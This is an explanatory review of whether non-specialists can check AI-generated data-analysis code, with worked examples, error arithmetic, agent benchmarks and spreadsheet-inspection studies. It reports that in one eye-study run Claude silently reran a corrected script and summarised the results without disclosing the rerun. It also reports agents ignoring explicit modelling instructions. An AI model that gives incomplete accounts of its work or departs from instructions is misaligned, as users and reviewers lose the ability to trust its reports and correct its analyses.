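# Can non-specialists audit AI-generated analysis code, and does seeing the code make trust in the results more accurate?

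## What a reader of AI-generated analysis code can check

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude can answer a question about a data file by writing a short program, running it and describing the output. This program, called the analysis code, loads, cleans, combines and summarises the data. Many assistants show the code to the user, and some let the user edit and rerun it.

Many intended users of AI analysis tools are non-specialists, meaning that they could not write the analysis code unaided. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026) introduces an agent that answers business questions for people who don't write queries, and OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis* tells readers that they need not be data scientists to use techniques such as regression. Many non-specialists are also domain experts, who know the subject of the data as a clinician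 knows blood pressure or a marketing manager knows customers. They used to ask an analyst for the number, and the analyst was responsible for the calculation. Now they have to check it themselves. Whether seeing the code helps them do so depends first on what any reader, even one fluent in Python, can learn from code.

### From a question to a number

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented case. Alex, who works for an online retailer, wants to know how many distinct products customers bought in November and later returned. He uploads a table of orders and asks an AI assistant how many "items" bought that month were returned. The assistant writes and runs code to read the file and do the analysis, then answers 5, with an explanation in plain English. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the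 answer, but two colleagues who did the analysis themselves got 2.

The assistant had added up the units returned, and Alex wanted products. In Python the two readings of "items" might differ by a single line:

```python
returned["quantity"].sum()     # units returned: 5
returned["sku"].nunique()      # distinct products returned: 2
```

Here `returned` holds the November orders that came back, and `sku` is the code that identifies a product. Both lines are correct Python. The fault entered at the very first step, where a loose English word became an exact operation, and everything after that went smoothly. Gu and colleagues expect misreadings of this sort to persist whatever model does the work, because the looseness belongs to ordinary language. (A better model might ask Alex which he meant, which would help.)

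Most current assistants are coding agents that write code, run it, read the outcome and revise it without a person at each step. This loop removes most of the mistakes that a computer can catch by itself before a person sees the code. A call to a function that does not exist, for example, stops the script, so it gets fixed. A silent error, which gives a wrong result without an error message, stays in the code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, used a simple version of this loop to prepare material for a survey, having Llama 3.1 70B generate code repeatedly until it ran without an execution error.

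### Four forms of disclosure

A user who is shown the least sees only the result. Alex would have seen only the number 5, which is a plausible count of returned items for a month.

A description of the method helps him more. "Kept the November orders that came back, then added up the quantity column" would let him catch the mistake without knowing any Python, provided he read it slowly and thought about what the quantity column holds. But the model writes the description, which can be wrong about the code. Microsoft warns in *What is Copilot in Excel?* that Copilot's explanations may be inaccurate even though they are fluent and grammatical. Virk and Liu showed their participants descriptions and hid the code, but they first checked every description by hand and corrected any that didn't match, which nobody does for ordinary users.

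Verbatim code is the exact code that ran, not a paraphrase of it. The fullest form is code that users can edit and rerun to test a suspicion. For example, they can replace the quantity line with the product line and see the result change from 5 to 2, but they have to suspect the line first.

According to their makers' documentation, the main products fall at different points on this range. For some data tasks, ChatGPT writes and runs Python in a notebook, a document made of short blocks of code ("cells") with their outputs. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result, and the course provider Coursera describes a "View analysis" button that opens the code. OpenAI's newer Data agent, which queries company databases, is closer to the description end of the range. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex*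 says users should check the source, time period, filters and metric definition, and can review the evidence by asking follow-up questions. Users can also ask for the database query itself, as one of OpenAI's sample prompts does. However, a query that a model writes out on request is newly generated text, so it matches the query that ran only if the model copied it accurately.

Microsoft's *Get an advanced data analysis using Copilot in Excel with Python* describes how Copilot writes Python code, explains it and inserts it into the workbook for people who are not experts in Python or Excel. The user can then edit, save and rerun each Python cell in a side panel (Microsoft, *Python in Excel code editor*).

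Claude Science, a desktop application for researchers, attaches the most to each figure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), each figure comes with the exact code, the software environment, a plain-language description and the full message history. Users can request changes in plain language, and the agent edits its own code. This is convenient, but it means that an edit is not evidence that the user has read the code. Google's agent for its Colab Enterprise notebooks presents each piece of code with buttons to accept it, accept and run it, or cancel. Google Cloud's *Use the Data Science Agent* is written for readers who already know how to write code in a notebook.

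### What verbatim code establishes

A reader who can follow the verbatim code can tell which operations produced the number. They can see that Alex's 5 is a sum of quantities, regardless of the explanation beside it. This is true only if the code shown is the code that ran, and if it ran on the data the user has in mind.

The code a reader sees may not be the code that produced the results, and it may not have run on all the data. A notebook keeps its variables in memory between cells. Suppose one cell removes patients under 18, and the agent later changes the cutoff to 16 but doesn't rerun the cell. The notebook now shows 16, but later results are still based on 18. Rerunning the whole notebook from an empty session exposes the mismatch. Claude Science addresses this problem with an execution log, which Anthropic defines as the particular cells that produced a given version of an output.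 OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may not analyse all of a file that is too large, too complex or badly laid out, so correct code can run on only some of the rows.

Even when both conditions hold, a reader can't check everything from the code. If one clinic entered its blood pressure readings in the wrong units, the average will be wrong, but the line that computes it will look the same. A reader also can't confirm from the code why a method was chosen, because the model also writes any comments that explain it.

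A reader can check the written summary without programming, by comparing its statements with the numbers in the results. In Anthropic's interface for developers, a response contains the commands that Claude ran, each with its result, followed by Claude's text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the results. Claude Science gives part of this job to a second AI agent, which flags numbers it cannot trace and figures that do not match their code. This reviewer compares claims with the record of what ran but, as Anthropic's *Claude Science* states, does not rerun the analysis, so it could well miss a wrong result that the summary reports accurately.

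### Four types of error

The mistakes that survive to reach a reader differ in what a person has to know in order to see them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation error | The code departs from the stated method | The description promises an average over patients, and the code averages over visits |
| Method error | The code correctly carries out an unsuitable method | Asked how far sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, the assistant tries only $1,000 |
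| Omission | A needed step or variable is absent, so no line of code shows the fault | An explanation of sudden sales peaks never considers holidays |
| Misreporting summary | The written summary does not match the output | The code prints a mean change of −5, and the summary reports a rise of 5 |

The pricing and holiday examples come from the marketing tasks that Virk and Liu gave to their model.

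Alex's 5 could be an implementation error or a method error, depending on how the explanation described the calculation. If the explanation was "counted the products returned", then code that adds up units is an implementation error, and Alex would have to look at the code or the data to find it. If it was "added up the units returned", the code matches the explanation but the method is wrong for his question, which he could have caught from the explanation alone.

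A good programmer can miss errors of method. Third Bit's *Coding*, a teaching guide to writing code with language models, gives an example using measurements of three penguin species. Across all the birds, the correlation between bill depth and body mass is about −0.47, so penguins with deeper bills seem to be lighter. Within each species, though, birds with deeper bills tend to be heavier. Pooling the species flips the sign because Gentoo penguins are heavier than the other two species and have shallower bills. An ornithologist might object to the pooled result without seeing the code, but a programmer who knows nothing about penguins would pass the code, because the one line that computes the correlation is correct.

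Omissions pose a different problem, because reading the code more carefully does little to reveal them. The reader has to know beforehand what the analysis should include. Domain experts should in principle have an advantage, since a marketing manager, for example, surely knows that holidays affect sales. Whether the manager would think of holidays while reading about a regression model is an empirical question.

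The case for showing verbatim code to non-specialists is therefore narrower. A faithful description of the analysis would expose most method errors, comparing the summary with the output exposes misreporting, and noticing an omission requires outside knowledge. Only implementation errors require seeing the code, or something equally close to the data, and non-specialists cannot read code well.

### A join that changes the answer

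Some implementation errors do give themselves away to a person who reads no Python. Suppose a clinician has a table of four patients with the change in each one's blood pressure after a treatment: −10, −10, −10 and +10. The mean change is −5. A second table lists clinic visits, one row per visit. The first three patients came once and the fourth came three times. The clinician asks for the average change per patient, along with some detail about the visits, and the assistant joins the two tables, which means matching their rows on a shared column:

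```python
data = patients.merge(visits, on="patient_id")
data["change"].mean()
```

The joined table has a row for every match:

| Patient | Change | Visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −10 | first |
| 2 | −10 | first |
| 3 | −10 | first |
| 4 | +10 | first |
| 4 | +10 | second |
| 4 | +10 | third |

The mean of the change column is now 0. A treatment that lowered blood pressure by 5 points on average appears to do nothing, because the one patient who got worse counts three times.

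A reader cannot tell from the command alone whether it is safe, because that depends on whether any patient appears more than once in the visits table. The command is valid, readable Python that uses the right tables and the right column, and it runs without errors.

The user may not know that a join took place, because ChatGPT merges datasets automatically when a question requires it. OpenAI gives the example of merging a customer table with a purchase table to total all purchases by customers on a gold plan. The join is right for that question, since each purchase should count once. But an average age of those customers, calculated from the same merged table, would count frequent buyers once for each purchase.

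A row count exposes the clinician's problem:

```python
print(len(patients), len(data))    # 4 6
```

Anyone who knows that the study had four patients can see that six is wrong. Third Bit recommends checks of this kind, comparing row counts with known totals and confirming that rows kept plus rows dropped equal the rows at the start. For joins, the guide mainly warns about the opposite fault, lost rows. An inner join, the default in `merge`, keeps only the rows with a match in both tables and drops the rest without a message. Switching to a left join prevents this loss by keeping every row of the first table, but it doesn't remove the repeats, so the clinician would still get six rows.

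The row count can also be right when the merge is wrong. Suppose patient 1 has no recorded visit and patient 4 has two. The inner join drops patient 1 and doubles patient 4, leaving the expected four rows, with changes of −10, −10, +10 and +10. The mean is again 0. Counting distinct patients reveals the error, because there are only three. A better check is `validate="one_to_one"`, which the programmer can add to the merge command. It makes Python stop with an error message if any patient appears twice in either table, but someone has to think of adding it.

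### How much a clean inspection is worth

If the clinician looks through an analysis and finds nothing wrong, how much this should raise confidence in the result depends on how often such analyses are wrong and on the reader's detection rate and false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of errors present that the reader finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct analyses that the reader wrongly flags.

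In a hypothetical set of 100 analyses, 20 are wrong, each with one error. The table compares three people who act on every analysis they have not flagged.

| Reader | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, flagged | Wrong, flagged | Wrong share of accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not look | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Finds 50% of errors, flags 10% of correct work | 72 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12% |
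| Finds 10% of errors, flags 10% of correct work | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 20% |

In general, with prior error probability $p$, detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the probability that an analysis is wrong after an inspection that found nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p = 0.20$, $d = 0.50$ and $f = 0.10$, the probability that the analysis is wrong after a clean inspection is 0.10 / 0.82, or about 0.12. With $d$ and $f$ both at 0.10, it is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.20, the same as before the inspection. A reader who flags wrong analyses no more often than right ones therefore has no reason to be more confident after a clean inspection. If $d$ is lower than $f$, a clean inspection raises the probability that the analysis is wrong.

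These values are only illustrations. Researchers estimate $p$ by testing AI systems on tasks with known answers, and $d$ and $f$ by giving reviewers material that contains known errors. According to the formula, if the false alarm rate stays at 10%, a reader has to find about 93% of the errors to reduce the chance of error from 20% to 2%.

The detection rate also averages over different kinds of error. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong analyses contain implementation errors and 10 contain omissions, and that a programmer who is new to the subject finds 8 of the implementation errors and 2 of the omissions. The overall rate is 50%, and a result that passes inspection has a 12% chance of being wrong, as before, but 8 of the 10 missed errors are omissions. A domain expert who cannot read code might well show the reverse pattern. Knowing that someone checked an analysis is therefore of little use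 without knowing who checked it and what errors they looked for.

The same arithmetic shows the difference between trust and reliance. Trust is a person's belief that a result is right, and reliance is acting on it. Reliance is calibrated when people act on right results and reject wrong ones. The reader who finds 10% of errors accepts 90 analyses out of 100 and may feel surer of each one after looking at the code, but a fifth of the accepted results are still wrong. Virk and Liu cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were incorrect. An experiment that only asks participants whether seeing the code makes them trust a result more cannot distinguish this misplaced trust from an improvement. It also has to include wrong results and measure how often people reject them.

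## Tests of AI systems: the errors left in analysis code

When a coding agent does a short, well-defined econometric task, the chance that its answer is wrong ($p$ in the formula above) is about 3%. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six major language models 40 tasks in Python and the statistical languages Stata and R. Each model worked both as a chatbot, which only wrote the script, and as an agent, which could also run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. Success rose from 84% for chatbots to 97% for agents, and most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna (both 2026 models), success rose from 79% to 97%.

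Agents removed almost all of the loud failures, in which the script does not run or does not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones. Most of the remaining failures across the six models were therefore silent. *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank blog post (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026), states that every remaining failure was silent, but that statement refers to the 79% to 97% results.

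For a rough estimate from these percentages, suppose that all 3 failures in every 100 agent runs were silent, and that the chatbot had twice as many silent failures. The chatbot would then have had about 6 silent failures and 10 loud ones per 100 runs. Its users would learn of most failures without looking for them, because the script stopped or a result was missing, while the agent's users would learn of hardly any.

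A low error rate also makes checking less rewarding. If 30 of 1,000 agent analyses are wrong, a reader who flags 50% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones will flag 15 wrong analyses and 97 correct ones. About 87% of the flags would be false alarms, and the reader might give up checking.

### Longer and less familiar work

The 3% does not apply to all statistical work. *DARE* (2026) tested ten models from late 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, on statistical tasks in R. The models got 682 of 1,000 runs wrong without a search tool for R's statistical packages, and 378 wrong with it. The tool corrected 333 wrong runs, so about 29 correct runs must have become wrong. Wrong numerical or statistical results were the most common failure in both conditions, at 358 runs without the tool and 209 with it. Singh and colleagues report that agents scored 77% to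 81% on the test their team uses to hire research assistants. They also found the agents' code complex and the reasons for its analytical decisions unclear.

Real analyses have many steps, too. If each of ten steps is right 97% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the whole analysis is right only about 74% of the time.

Complete papers seem to do much worse. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in *The Economist* about APE, a project in which AI agents write entire economics papers. David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of these papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The verifier surely raises some false alarms, so 842 in 1,000 is only a rough estimate of $p$. In a separate exercise, AI models and a human reviewer checked 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals and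 found grave errors in about one in ten, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Plans that the code does not follow

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, looked at the errors line by line, which gives a better idea than counts like these of what a reader would have to notice. They used a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease of central vision, because its data and R script are public. Between February and July 2026 they gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products: Chat; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, the most autonomous of the three.

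Each product did each of three assignments three times, for a total of 27 runs. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it drafted a statistical plan from a list of outcomes and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan that the investigators had written. Of the 18 runs that involved an analysis, 17 finished.

The investigators planned to leave the number of injections out of the main regression and explained why, but all eight completed runs included it. The regression estimates how starting vision affects the rate at which eyes reach good vision, defined as 70 letters on an eye chart. In the reference analysis, five extra letters at the start raise that rate by about 43%. Four of the eight runs still gave about 43%. The other four gave between 22% and 26%, and Wu and colleagues attribute two of these lower estimates to the extra variable.

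An R formula for such a regression might look like this (the variable names are invented):

```r
coxph(Surv(start, stop, reached_70) ~ vision + age + injections)
```

The names after the tilde are the variables in the model. A clinician who knew that injections did not belong there could spot the word without knowing any R. Wu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would do so, because experienced researchers did the checking.

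Claude's own plans were no better a guide to its code. The most detailed of the nine plans excluded the injection count, but the script included it. The vaguest plan accompanied the script that selected eyes most accurately. This is an argument for showing non-specialists the verbatim code, since a plan is written before the code exists, and a person can approve every sentence of it and still get a different analysis.

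Ecologists found the same problem with older models. Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*, written by one of the researchers, describes a test that Brown and colleagues published in *Fish and Fisheries* in 2026. They used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and two variants of Kimi K2, all released in 2025. Each model did three tasks ten times: relating fish abundance to coral habitat, fitting a growth curve, and estimating the expected catch from each young fish that joins a stock. They gave the agents several pages of instructions, including not to apply natural mortality to the first age class in the catch model. Both Claude models repeatedly applied it anyway, which changed the catch estimates.

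Some of the failures were missing checks. Brown and colleagues deliberately did not ask for a check of collinearity, a strong correlation between a model's predictors that makes their separate effects hard to tell apart. The predictors in the coral task were strongly correlated, and no agent checked. In the eye study, no run tested whether each variable's effect stayed constant over time, as the regression assumes, and only one mentioned the assumption. When Wu and colleagues later asked for such tests, Claude did them in 17 of 18 runs. A short request was enough, but the user had to know what to request. Comparing the results with the published study would not have helped, because the published model violated the assumption.

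### What reaches the summary

Checking the text against the output would have caught few of these errors, because Claude copied the numbers correctly in nearly all runs. A clinician then rated 17 narrative summaries for interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings. Eight were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor issues, and two had clinically meaningful errors.

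One of those two reported that the drug aflibercept was better at bringing eyes to good vision, although the original study had found no difference between drugs. In the other, Claude reported that eyes that started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical. It had switched from R to Python and split the follow-up periods into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the reference. The split also raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks eyes by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better.

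An eye doctor might well object to the reversed result without seeing the code, so Wu and colleagues seem to go too far in considering it undetectable without expert code review. Their own proposed remedies include checking whether results are biologically plausible. Finding the cause, though, would take someone who reads the code or at least looks at the row count.

In one run, Claude's plan treated vision as a continuous measure, but its script sorted vision into categories and crashed. Claude corrected the script, ran it again and summarised the new results without disclosing the rerun. Anyone who opened the first script would have read code that produced none of the reported numbers.

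### Why running it again is a weak check

A user who cannot read code can still run the analysis several times and check whether the answers agree. This check works well if mistakes are random, but many of the mistakes in the eye study were not.

When Claude wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs selected 5,794 eyes for the first outcome, as did one Cowork run. The reference analysis has 5,978. The scripts used a strict inequality, such as `>` instead of `>=`, and so dropped 184 eyes that lay exactly on a boundary. A reader could mistake the matching counts for confirmation. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every run, so the missing eyes hardly affected the headline figure, and a reader could not have noticed the omission from it. Claude could recall the published figure of 5,978 when asked in a separate session without the data, but it had not used it to correct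 the scripts.

Suppose that a share $s$ of tasks misleads every run in the same way, and that on all other tasks each run goes wrong independently with probability $q$. The probability that all $k$ runs are wrong is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

If 20% of analyses are wrong and no errors are shared ($s = 0$, $q = 0.20$), three runs are all wrong 0.8% of the time. When all three agree, their answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time, even if wrong runs always produce the same number. If half of the errors are shared ($s = 0.10$, $q = 0.11$), a single run is still wrong about 20% of the time, but three runs are all wrong 10% of the time. When all three agree, their answer can be wrong in about 14% of cases. Adding more runs cannot reduce the chance that all are wrong below $s$.

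Software repair offers some evidence on how large $s$ can be. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5, Llama 4 and a Gemini model each made five attempts at 50 tasks. GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix on all five attempts for 19 tasks, Llama 4 for 33 and Gemini for 4. On such tasks, a model's five attempts resembled one another far more than on tasks where its success varied, which suggests that it misread the problem in the same way each time. Eight tasks went unsolved by all three models. These proportions will not apply directly to data analysis, which is a different task, or to models newer than GPT-5 and Llama 4, which date from 2025, but the pattern is the same as in the eye study.

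Changing the programming language removes some of the shared errors. In *Claude Code 24*, the economist Scott Cunningham proposes having Claude write the same analysis in several languages and comparing the results. In Stata, the command `replace x = 10 if x > 10` also overwrites missing values, because Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number. The equivalent R or Python code would not, so the results would differ and someone would investigate. The method suits calculations with a fixed answer, not those that draw random numbers. It also relies on errors being independent across languages, but a misread eligibility rule would give the same wrong cohort in all three.

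The fisheries researchers sensibly recommend repeated runs, since accuracy in their test varied a lot from run to run. When runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the question can be read in more than one way. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a result is correct, especially when all the runs use the same model.

### Correct scripts with different answers

Results can differ between runs even when none of the runs contains a mistake. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave the same trading records to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6 (both 2026 models). The records covered SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, from 2015 to 2024. Each agent worked alone on six hypotheses, including whether daily trading volume had changed.

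Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both are right, because the number of shares traded fell over the decade while the fund's price rose enough to increase their total dollar value. "Volume" can be read in two ways, as "items" could in Alex's case, but here the two readings give opposite trends. A reviewer could go through any one of these scripts, find nothing wrong, and not learn that the other answer existed.

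The agents' estimates differed mainly because some questions were loosely defined. Gao and Xiao had defined the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. The middle half of those estimates spanned only 0.43 percentage points a year, compared with 10.69 for trading volume.

The choice of method also depends on the model. To judge whether the market had become more efficient, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured autocorrelation, which is how far one price change predicts the next. All 50 Opus agents used a different measure, the variance ratio. A user who ran Opus 50 times would have seen every run use the same measure, with no sign of an alternative. When the agents later saw the five papers that AI reviewers had rated highest, 62 of the 87 that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao attribute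 the switch to imitation, so agreement among agents that have read one another's work is even weaker evidence than agreement among agents working alone. Independent runs are at least cheap, with a median cost of $3.17 and a median time of 53 minutes.

Even a careful description of an analysis leaves choices open. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and methods descriptions from 48 social science papers, but not the original code. The agents recovered most of the results, and the failures came from their own errors and from details missing from the descriptions.

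Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, traced such gaps in a study of immigration and support for social policy. They asked Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), both running 2026 models, to reproduce 72 published coefficients. With the original code, the agents matched every coefficient exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% on all three published statistics. When given the regression specification, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for about 92% of coefficients, and Codex for about 98%. Four choices about the sample appeared only in the original code, including how to handle 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the household income column. Verbatim code is therefore worth keeping even for a user who cannot read it, because someone else can find decisions in it that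 no description mentions.

Alizadeh and colleagues also had each agent test the broader hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, in 20 independent runs. Claude Code estimated 1,058 versions of the regression. With each run weighted equally, 77% of the estimates showed no clear effect, 19% a significant negative effect and 4% a significant positive one. For 20 human teams working on the same data, the shares were 59%, 22% and 19%. A single script with one regression could have given any of these three results, and checking that its code was correct would not show which.

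### A researcher's stated expectations

Alizadeh and colleagues found little evidence that agents choose among the many defensible versions to give users the results they hope for. When the prompt gave the researcher's prior view, the agents made some different choices of method, but neither the estimates nor the final verdicts changed meaningfully.

An explicit prompt to confirm the hypothesis had a larger effect. Claude Code's written conclusions changed substantially, but its coefficients did not change as much. Codex's output hardly changed. This evidence comes from one hypothesis and two agents, but it suggests checking how the agent gets from its estimates to its conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish between the choice of analysis, the rule that turns estimates into a verdict, and the way the agent applies that rule. Suppose the rule is that the hypothesis holds if four of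 six estimates are negative and statistically significant. If only two are, and the agent still concludes that the hypothesis holds, a user can find the error by counting, without reading code. The user does need to have the rule in writing before the results arrive.

### Where each failure shows

| Where it shows | Examples | What the reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a line of code | The injection count in the regression, mortality in the first age class, `>` in place of `>=` | The plan or rule that the line should follow |
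| Only in the data | Follow-up split into too many rows, strongly correlated predictors, 999,996 as a household income | Row counts, ranges and correlations, and an idea of what they should be |
| Only by comparison with alternatives | Volume in dollars or in shares, autocorrelation or variance ratio | Results from other defensible scripts |

Some coding errors are easy for a programmer to spot and nearly impossible for anyone else. Singh and colleagues give the example of Stata's `merge m:m`, which can match records incorrectly when the identifiers are not unique. A Stata user would distrust it on sight. The strict inequality in the eye study, by contrast, uses a valid operator, `>`, and is wrong only because of the eligibility rule. A clinician may know that rule better than the programmer does and, if asked, could say at once whether an eye exactly on the boundary should count.

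Other errors, like the one in the clinician's join, can be found only by looking at the code and the data together. Singh and colleagues also mention `duplicates drop, force`, which keeps the first record for each identifier and drops the rest. This does harm only if the dropped records differ from the ones kept.

Trading volume rose or fell depending on whether it was measured in dollars or shares, and reading a single script, however closely, would not have shown this. A user who could not program could have found out by asking the agent to count shares instead of dollars, if they had thought of it.

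## Experiments and audits with reviewers who can read the formulas or code

Several of the errors in the eye and fisheries studies were visible in the script, but a reader still has to notice them. The number that a competent reader notices is a useful benchmark for non-specialists. Non-specialists probably won't find many more implementation errors than that, but those with domain expertise may find more method errors and omissions.

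The oldest experiments of this kind used spreadsheets and predate AI assistants by decades. Their tools are outdated, but people's ability to concentrate on a page of formulas has presumably not changed much since.

### Spreadsheets with and without formulas

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) tested the effect of showing spreadsheet formulas, which is very close to showing code because a formula is the exact operation behind a number. They planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and asked 113 MBA students to find them. Two groups worked on screen, one with the formulas and one with only the values. Two more worked on paper, one with a list of the formulas attached and one without. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type directly under its value.

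The students found about half of the errors, and those who had the formulas found no more than those who had only the numbers. If the groups were of equal size, about 45 students had the formulas and about 45 did not. That is enough to detect a gain of 20 percentage points, but it could easily miss a gain of five.

Formulas might add so little because reviewers have to suspect a number before they check it, whether or not they can see the formula. In an invented example, a spreadsheet lists quarterly sales of 200, 300, 250 and 400 above a total of 750. A student who suspects the total can find the error with the formulas, by seeing that `=SUM(B2:B4)` stops one row short, or without them, by adding up the four figures and getting 1,150.

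A spreadsheet with hidden formulas still displays its intermediate values, whereas an assistant that hides its code may hide everything between the data file and the answer. Hiding code therefore probably deprives a reader of more information than hiding formulas did. The 1996 result shows that people who can read formulas don't necessarily find more errors when they have them, but it doesn't show that code is useless.

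Students with printouts found more errors than students working on screen, but students who had formulas printed under the values found no more than the rest. *An experimental study of spreadsheet presentation and error detection* (1996), the conference version of the paper, reports that the advantage of printouts held with or without formulas. Students with printouts also took longer, which may fully explain their advantage. In exploratory results, students with formulas seemed to flag fewer correct cells, and students' reported search methods seemed to account for some of the differences between them.

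In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) point out that most laboratory experiments didn't train people to find errors. The detection rates therefore measure how well people who know the tool find errors without training. A non-specialist who opens the code panel has neither the training nor knowledge of the tool.

It is less clear how much expertise helps. Powell and colleagues write that in an earlier experiment by Galletta's group, where people found about 55% of the errors, expertise in accounting and expertise in spreadsheets both contributed. But *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in what appears to be the same experiment, spreadsheet experience saved time but had no effect on the number of errors found. In web surveys by Purser and Chadwick, also covered in the 2008 review, experienced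 users found a much higher percentage of errors than novices. Explaining the types of error beforehand led people to find more design flaws but fewer of the errors that made a number wrong.

### Readers who miss the same errors

Adding readers can help catch more errors. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 undergraduates in information systems inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. They found 63% of the errors when working alone under a procedure meant to stop them from rushing, and 83% when working in groups.

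No group found an error that all of its members had missed, and one group left out an error that one of its members had found. Combining the three members' separate lists would have caught at least as many errors as the group meeting did.

Even as pooling, 83% is low. If each person had missed errors independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three would find a given error would be

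$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 0.95$$

The shortfall suggests that the members tended to miss the same errors. A mixture of easy and hard errors would have this effect. If each student had an 80% chance of finding each of six errors and a 12% chance of finding each of the other two, a student working alone would find 63% on average and three together would find about 82%, very close to what happened. Panko found that certain types of error were especially hard to detect. A second human reader therefore adds less than a statistically independent check would, for much the same reason that a second run of the same model does.

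The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone, so a reviewer's own sense of having been thorough is weak evidence.

By 2016, researchers had run nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and Panko puts the average detection rate at 60%. Detection rates varied widely around that average. In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 10% found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found the simplest, and no one found all 14. Panko also reports that detection rates tend to be very low for omissions, especially those that come from misunderstanding the situation.

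Inspectors find a smaller share of the errors in computer programs than in spreadsheets. In the software studies that Panko cites, a single inspector found 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of code, which is why software companies that inspect code formally do so in teams. These inspectors could read the language, so it would be surprising if a non-specialist shown a Python script found 60% of its implementation errors.

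The detection rate per error also overstates how well reviewers do, because an analysis with several errors stays wrong until someone finds them all. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three errors, independently, they will find all three about 22% of the time.

When people work with a spreadsheet, they find some errors they missed while building it. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Teo and Tan in which 70 people built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its inputs to answer what-if questions. Only 13 of them corrected any errors in the process, and the changes introduced new errors that offset the improvement.

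### Seven hours with real research code

Finding eight errors on one page is easy compared with checking real research code. The 48 social science papers that Kohler and colleagues used to test agents come with an average of 5,324 lines of code each. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *PNAS*) reports a trial in which researchers searched published studies of this kind for errors.

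The organisers held seven events between February and November 2024. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked in Stata or R. The organisers put them into 103 teams, usually of three, and randomly assigned each team to work without AI ("human-only"), with ChatGPT as a helper ("AI-assisted") or entirely through ChatGPT ("AI-led"). AI-led teams had to upload the files to ChatGPT and rely on its responses. Their members were not supposed to read the article or look at the data and code themselves.

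Each team received a published study with its data and scripts, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two further analyses to test how well the results held up. The organisers already knew of errors in the studies but had not made them public.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
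| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the claims, for example by changing the main outcome variable. The human-only teams reported 56 major errors, the AI-assisted teams 26 and the AI-led teams 8. These totals count an error once for each team that found it. The human-only teams' lead over the other two groups was statistically significant, but none of the differences in minor errors was.

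Brodeur and colleagues also compared the errors each team found with those already known. The average team missed 84.6% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, and AI-assisted teams missed about 4 points more, a gap that could easily be due to chance. That puts the miss rate at roughly 78% for the human-only teams, which were made up of trained researchers who had the code and data.

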